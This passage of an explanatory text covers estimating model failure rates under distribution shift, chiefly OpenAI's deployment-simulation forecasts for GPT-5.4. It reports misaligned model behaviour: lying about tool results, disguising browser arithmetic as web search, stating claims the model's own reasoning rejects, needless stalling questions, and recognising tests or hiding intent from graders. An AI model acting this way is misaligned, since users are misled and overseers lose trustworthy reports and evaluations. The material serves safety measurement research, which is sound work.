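Weights that account for the doctors' reasons can help only if the records contain those reasons and every kind of patient has some chance of being tested. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that the standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything relevant, because if experts always reject a certain kind of case, there are no outcomes to reweight. They propose using the experts' decisions as extra labels where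 the experts consistently agree, but the accuracy of these labels depends on the experts' judgment. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) instead fills in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions, which assumes that cases without outcomes follow the same pattern as similar cases with them.

A random audit avoids these assumptions. If nobody tests the 830 unflagged patients, the model's error could be anything from 9% to 92%. Testing 83 of them at random and finding two with the disease narrows the range to between about 9% and 16%. An audit can cost more than the tests themselves. For example, a bank that wants to know whether rejected applicants would repay has to lend to a few of them.

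No audit can obtain some outcomes. In predicting recovery from brain injury, for example, treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery anyone can observe. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) therefore scores the model separately on two groups. It uses the usual measures for patients whose outcome is certain, and relies on experts' guesses about what would have happened to the others.

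## Language models and live conversations

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, which reads a conversation and writes the next reply instead of choosing from a fixed set of categories. The same framework still applies if the input x is the conversation so far, up to the user's latest message, and the missing label records whether the reply is a failure, such as a false claim to have finished a task. The failure rate depends on which conversations arrive and how the model replies to them:

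failure rate = Σ q(x) · Σ m(r|x) · P(failure | x, r)

Here q(x) is how common a conversation is in deployment, and m(r|x) is the chance that model m answers it with reply r.

Labels are less scarce here than in a hospital. An automated grader, a second language model with written instructions for recognising one kind of failure, can label hundreds of thousands of replies, though it makes mistakes. Before release, developers lack the inputs, because nobody has talked to the new model yet. Their usual test prompts are a poor substitute because they choose many of them for being difficult, so the failure rate on those prompts doesn't show how often the model will fail in ordinary use.

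### How deployment simulation works

In June 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published a method called deployment simulation. It uses conversations with the previous model in place of the conversations that the new model will have. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it, including the old reply.
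2. Have the candidate model write a new reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix a grader for each known kind of failure and count how many replies it flags. The share of flagged replies is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

If a grader flags 25 of 100,000 simulated replies as hateful, the forecast is 25 per 100,000. The method needs no importance weights because it uses the old mix of conversations as a stand-in for the new one. It simulates only one reply per conversation, and simulating several didn't clearly improve the estimates in early experiments.

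### The GPT-5.4 forecasts

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models, and excluded business accounts, API use and conversations with attached files.

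The forecasts for GPT-5.4 covered 20 kinds of failure. Some were disallowed content, such as harassment, and others were misaligned actions, such as lying about what a tool had returned. The team pre-registered the test, meaning that it filed its forecasts and planned analysis before looking at the outcomes. It filed the first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

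The baseline was a set of "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models fail. OpenAI reports results on them in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. When a failure rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, deployment simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for challenging prompts.

Those percentages come from only 13 cases pooled across three releases, with 12 correct predictions against 7 for challenging prompts. For GPT-5.4 alone, the counts were 4 out of 4 against 2 out of 4. Three of the six misses by challenging prompts were for extremism, where the prompts produced no failures and so gave no prediction. Without extremism, the counts are 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10. The advantage is consistent, but the sample is too small to show how large it is.

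Predicting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7. The table shows some results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Kind of failure | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
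| Presenting information as true after reasoning that it isn't | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but presents this as a web search. The forecast was 21 times too low, and assuming that the rate would stay at 11.0 would have been closer.

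The test did not support the first pre-registered hypothesis, that the simulation would beat this assumption of no change overall. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The score depends on the probability each forecast gave to the observed count, so common failures have the most influence. The simulation's gain on lying about tools and its loss on false information almost cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit. Where the rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, the simulation was closer in 8 of 11 cases.

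The second hypothesis was that the simulation would estimate rates better than challenging prompts did. This held for 6 of 9 kinds of disallowed content (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't count this as a confirmed prediction, because by then they had seen the outcomes and corrected a mistake that had weakened the challenging-prompts estimates.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can miss because the conversations have changed or because the simulation differs from the live service. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also simulated GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Write R(old) for its simulated failure rate on GPT-5.2's conversations and R(new) for the rate on its own. Then

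forecast / measured rate = [R(old) / R(new)] × [R(new) / measured rate]

The first factor shows the effect of the change in conversations. In the second, the model and the mix of conversations are the same, so any difference comes from the simulation.

Without simulation error, the largest miss would have been about 2.5-fold, so the simulation must have contributed at least an 8-fold error to the calculator-hacking forecast. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that their software generated replies differently from the live service, a problem they have since fixed.

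A method tuned on labelled data can become less reliable if the model runs even slightly differently in deployment. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) studies a method that returns a set of possible answers and uses labelled data to choose how large the set must be to contain the right answer 90% of the time. The study varied the numerical precision of the model's weights and the temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most likely answers. For one choice of deployment settings on a multiple-choice test, the sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time, averaged over eight small models, when the labelled data came from the same settings. The average was 63.9% when the labelled data came from other settings.

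Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the prediction set includes every answer with a probability of at least 10%. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to 78%, 20% and 2%. The third answer then drops out of the set, even if it is the right one. A shift test on the questions would detect nothing, because neither the questions nor the model's training has changed.

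The small error from changing conversations is encouraging, but it was measured on similar models released a few months apart. A new model may attract different users or let people do new things. For example, if it can book flights, people will ask it to, and no old conversation will contain such a request with the right tools available. Williams and colleagues say their results aren't evidence of robustness to such step changes.

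Failure rates can also change while the model stays the same. For a typical kind of failure, the rate varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one model to the next. Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this variation. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations, although a longer period would cover more seasonal changes.

### Finding a failure that nobody had listed

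Calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1, was also the only significant new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues know of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. Their automated search found the behaviour when they later ran it on a simulation of that release, so they conclude that the search would have caught it in advance. But they already knew what had gone wrong, and the behaviour was relatively common, so this one success is weak evidence that the search would find subtler failures.

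The search of real conversations found no new kind of failure in GPT-5.4. Under the pre-registered analysis, this is evidence that none occurs more often than about 2.9 times per 100,000 replies. At that rate, about 20 cases would appear in 700,000 replies, and the chance of fewer than 10 would be 0.5%. This reasoning assumes that the search finds every behaviour that appears at least ten times, which is a strong assumption for a failure nobody has described.

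### Agents and simulated tools

The hardest conversations to simulate are those with agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools, such as by running commands or editing files. A single task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and the team can't always recreate the files and websites as they were. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems instead could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

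Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to imitate the tools' responses. They worked with about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex, its coding agent. The imitating model could consult:

- the original record, so that an identical command could get an identical response
- the code as it stood at the time
- a database of past tool calls and their responses
- network services, in read-only form.

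To test realism, GPT-5.4 was shown a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of this help and 49.5% when it had all of it, compared with 50% for guessing. Simulating GPT-5.4 on its own past tasks gave failure rates similar to the real ones.

Both results are promising, but GPT-5.4 could mistake a simulation for real use even if the simulation leaves out the rare tool response that triggers a failure. GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools, and it might not detect patterns typical of its own output. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the original record is less useful when the new model acts differently from the old one. Simulating GPT-5.4 on its own tasks probably understates how large this problem would be for a new model.

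OpenAI has kept using the method, forecasting changes in disallowed content for GPT-5.6 and running a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks for GPT-6 Astra.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also used WildChat, a public collection of chats. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 to people who agreed to share their conversations. The team had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations.

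The forecasts were off by 2.44-fold on average, compared with 1.75-fold for forecasts from recent private conversations. They were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure, compared with 50% for guessing. So an outsider could get a rough idea of which failures are common, but would often be wrong about whether a new model is better or worse.

In a companion post on WildChat, OpenAI found that the forecasts were worst where current use differs most from the 2023 conversations, especially for technical and agentic failures. Reweighting those conversations could not have fixed this if they contain almost nothing like today's coding tasks.

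Outsiders also can't read the reasoning that the models write before answering. For misaligned actions, hiding this reasoning from the graders raised the average error from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. All these tests used OpenAI's models. WildChat consists of ChatGPT conversations, so it may be less useful for forecasting how other companies' models behave.

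### What automated graders leave open

Comparing forecasts with later counts tests whether the graders flag the same share of replies before and after release, not whether their judgments are correct.

Suppose that 20 of every 100,000 replies contain a certain failure. The grader catches 80% of these and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other replies:

0.8 × 20 + 10 = 26 flags per 100,000

If the grader makes the same mistakes in both settings, the simulation will predict 26 and the count after release will be 26, so the forecast will look perfect even though the true rate is 20 and 10 of the 26 flags are false.

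A comparison between models can go wrong even if the grader's instructions stay the same. If the new model's writing style doubles the number of false flags from 10 to 20, the total count rises from 26 to 36 with no new failures. Unusual requests from users can have a similar effect. In tests of GPT-5.5, OpenAI traced a low score for hateful content to requests to translate hateful text. Those requests don't break the company's rules.

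To detect misaligned actions, the graders rely on the model's written reasoning to reveal its intent. If a future model hid its intent, the graders would miss these failures both in the simulation and in real use. The forecast and the later count would then agree, but both would be too low.

A labelled audit could reveal these errors, but a random sample would be inefficient. If 20 in every 100,000 replies are failures, a sample of 3,000 would contain fewer than one failure on average. It would be more efficient to check many of the flagged replies, which shows how many flags are false, and a sample of unflagged replies chosen to include likely missed failures.

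### Tests that a model can recognise

Many test prompts look so different from real conversations that a model can tell them apart, an ability called evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test might behave better in it than in real use.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2. They asked separate copies of the model whether each conversation came from real use or a test. They also searched its reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, and for "metagaming", their term for any reasoning about how people oversee it.

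| Source of conversations | Classified as a test | States that it is being tested | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

GPT-5.2 acts here as a domain classifier, and its near-perfect accuracy on the scheming tests means that they have almost no overlap with real use. It classifies 99.99% of the tests and 5.38% of real conversations as tests, so the total variation distance between the two is at least 99.99% − 5.38%, or about 95 points. Even if each input's chance of failure stayed the same, an error rate measured on those tests would put almost no limit on the error rate in use.

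For example, suppose a model fails on 0.1% of the inputs it takes for tests and on 5% of those it takes for real use. If it recognises every test, its measured failure rate is 0.1%. If it takes 5% of real conversations for tests, its failure rate in use is

0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 5% ≈ 4.8%

Reweighting the test results could not recover this figure, because they include no case in which the model believed the conversation was real.

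These measurements don't show that GPT-5.2 behaves this way. Its judgments relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions, and it can recognise an exam without changing its answer. The 26.80% figure also depends heavily on one test. About 6,000 of the roughly 10,000 conversations in the scheming tests came from a test of whether the model would sabotage a safety evaluation. GPT-5.2 stated that it was being tested in 43.68% of those 6,000, which accounts for nearly all the cases. In many of the other scheming tests, it never did so.

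The similar figures for simulated and real conversations are reassuring, but they are based only on asking whether each conversation came from real use or a test. A classifier trained specifically to tell simulated replies from real ones might find differences that this question didn't reveal.

### Rare failures

Even a perfect simulation can't precisely measure the rate of failures that rarely appear in its sample. If a grader flags 10 of 100,000 replies, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 5 to 18 per 100,000. If the next model has 20 flags in another 100,000 replies, the observed rate has doubled, but a difference at least that large would occur about 10% of the time even if the true rates were the same.

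OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies would contain no failures 37% of the time. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the team would have to simulate about 30 million conversations.

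Grader errors also become a bigger problem. A grader that wrongly flags one reply in 10,000 would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real failure of this kind, and someone would have to sort through them to find the real one.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations that are likely to cause failures and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, as in active testing. Measuring rare failures could then take much less work, if the team can guess where they occur. This method can't help with a failure that depends on a new tool, since no past conversation involved the tool. The team would need tests written specifically for such failures, although a model may recognise them as tests.

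### How prompts change over time and between users

WildChat also shows how quickly the messages people send to chatbots change. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) introduced LENS, a framework that divides the English prompts by time, type of user and location. It pairs the resulting groups into 192 combinations of old and new data.

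They measured the shift with MAUVE, a score based on numerical representations of text that is close to 1 for similar collections and close to 0 for very different ones. To measure the shift's effect, they trained small language models on the old data and compared each with an "oracle" model trained on data from the new setting. GPT-4o judged which model gave the better answer to prompts from the new setting.

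| Type of shift | MAUVE score | Old-data model lost | Old-data model won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later period | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Different type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Different location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Random samples of the same prompts had a MAUVE score of 0.96, so all three shifts are real. The "73% average loss" in the paper's summary means that the models trained on old data lost 73% of these comparisons. It doesn't mean that their accuracy fell by 73%, because an answer can lose a comparison and still be correct and useful.

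When the data shifted over time, both the size of the shift and the share of losses tended to grow with the gap between the old and new data. But across the three types of shift, size did not reliably predict harm. Prompts differed less between types of user than between periods, yet models lost about twice as often when the type of user changed. This may be partly because the oracle for a later period also trained on the earlier prompts, so the two models shared much of their training data, while the models for different types of user had separate training sets.

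Seegmiller and Preum trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on at most a few tens of thousands of conversations each, so these results may not apply to much larger models. They do give teams that forecast failures from old conversations a reason to check who the users are as well as how old the data is, because a forecast based on heavy users may be wrong for newcomers even if the data is only a week old.

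### Variables that the model's text representation leaves out

Importance weighting is harder for text because a method must turn each text into a list of numbers before it can calculate weights. Anything the list leaves out becomes a hidden variable, even if a reader could see it in the text. Information outside the text, such as who wrote it, may be missing too.

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, calculate how far such omissions could move an estimate. They start with a "doubly robust" estimate, which combines importance weights with a second model that predicts the loss on each input. It is correct if either the weights or the predictions are. Covariate shift has to hold once all the missing information is included. The bias is then at most

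ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν

The team can calculate two of these terms from its data:

- σ is the typical size of the error in predicting the loss.
- ν² is the average squared importance weight. It is 1 if the two sets of texts look the same and grows as they differ.

The other three describe the missing variables:

- C_Y² is the share of the unexplained variation in the loss that they would explain.
- C_D² is the proportion by which they would increase ν².
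- ρ is the correlation between their effect on the loss and their effect on the weights.

The missing variables cause bias only if they affect the errors, differ between the two settings, and do both for the same kinds of input. (The paper defines ρ as a squared correlation, but the derivation needs the correlation itself. Squaring it would make the bound too small.)

For example, suppose a model errs on 10% of evaluation inputs and the adjusted estimate for deployment is 12%. If the second model can't predict the errors at all, σ is 0.3. Let ν² be 2, C_Y² be 10%, C_D² be 20% and ρ be 0.5:

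0.5 × 0.316 × 0.447 × 0.3 × 1.414 ≈ 3 points

The deployment error could then be as high as 15%, or 18% if ρ were 1.

As with the limit Γ, someone has to choose C_Y, C_D and ρ, because they can't be estimated from unlabelled data. Lin and colleagues suggest deliberately hiding some known features and measuring how strongly they would have affected the estimate. This gives a sense of scale, but the variables that are actually missing may have stronger effects.

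One test of the approach used GPT-4.1 on school competition mathematics problems. The deployment data were two altered versions of the same problems. One changed only surface details, such as the numbers, and the other required different reasoning. The standard adjusted estimate was too optimistic for both, and more so when the reasoning had changed.

Most of the simpler text representations gave a ν² close to 1 for the harder problems, which suggests nearly perfect overlap. These representations missed the change in reasoning, so the weights had nothing to correct. A team could easily mistake the high ν² for evidence that its old evaluation still applied. Lin and colleagues' worst-case bound reached the true performance once they assumed the missing variables were strong enough, but they needed labels from the altered problems to find out how strong.

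### Calibrating confidence without correct answers

For questions with a definite answer, a team can compare a model with itself. If it gives the same answer when asked again, that answer is more likely to be right. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, use this to calibrate confidence without labels. Their method, BASC, works as follows:

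1. Ask the model each unlabelled question twice and record whether the two final answers agree.
2. Give each first answer a score. This can be the average probability of the words in the response, or a score that a simple model learns from the language model's internal activations and additional pairs of answers.
3. Fit a function that never decreases as the score rises and turns each score into a rate of agreement.

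Two answers to a question either match or don't, but many pairs with similar scores show how often such answers match. If the answers match in 70% of pairs with a certain score, the function assigns that score a confidence of 70%. When a user later asks a question, the model answers once and the function converts that answer's score into a confidence.

With enough questions, the method's confidence is mathematically guaranteed to match the rate of agreement, provided the new questions come from the same distribution as the old ones. Zollo and colleagues tested the method when the distributions differ, by calibrating on one set of languages or questions and testing on another. The table shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. The last row shows the result of asking each question 100 times and using the share of answers that agree, instead of a fitted function.

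| Source of confidence | Maths, same set | Maths, other set | General questions, same set | General questions, other set | Maths, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | 10.2 | 10.1 | 29.3 | 29.0 | 13.5 |
| BASC with word probabilities | 4.5 | 14.0 | 9.4 | 18.0 | 8.1 |
| BASC with a learned score | 4.6 | 9.5 | 11.9 | 15.7 | 7.6 |
| 100 answers per question | 3.7 | 3.5 | 14.4 | 14.1 | 4.5 |

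BASC still helped with new languages and new sets of general questions, but less than without a shift. In mathematics, the version based on word probabilities became worse than no calibration. The relationship between those probabilities and agreement differed between the two sets of problems.

A team can avoid much of this problem by refitting the function on questions from its own deployment, which requires no correct answers. But refitting can't correct the confidence where the model repeats its mistakes. If the model gives the same answer to a question 70% of the time, and such answers are right only half the time, BASC will still report about 70% confidence. On the general questions, even 100 answers per question left an average gap of about 14 points between agreement and accuracy.
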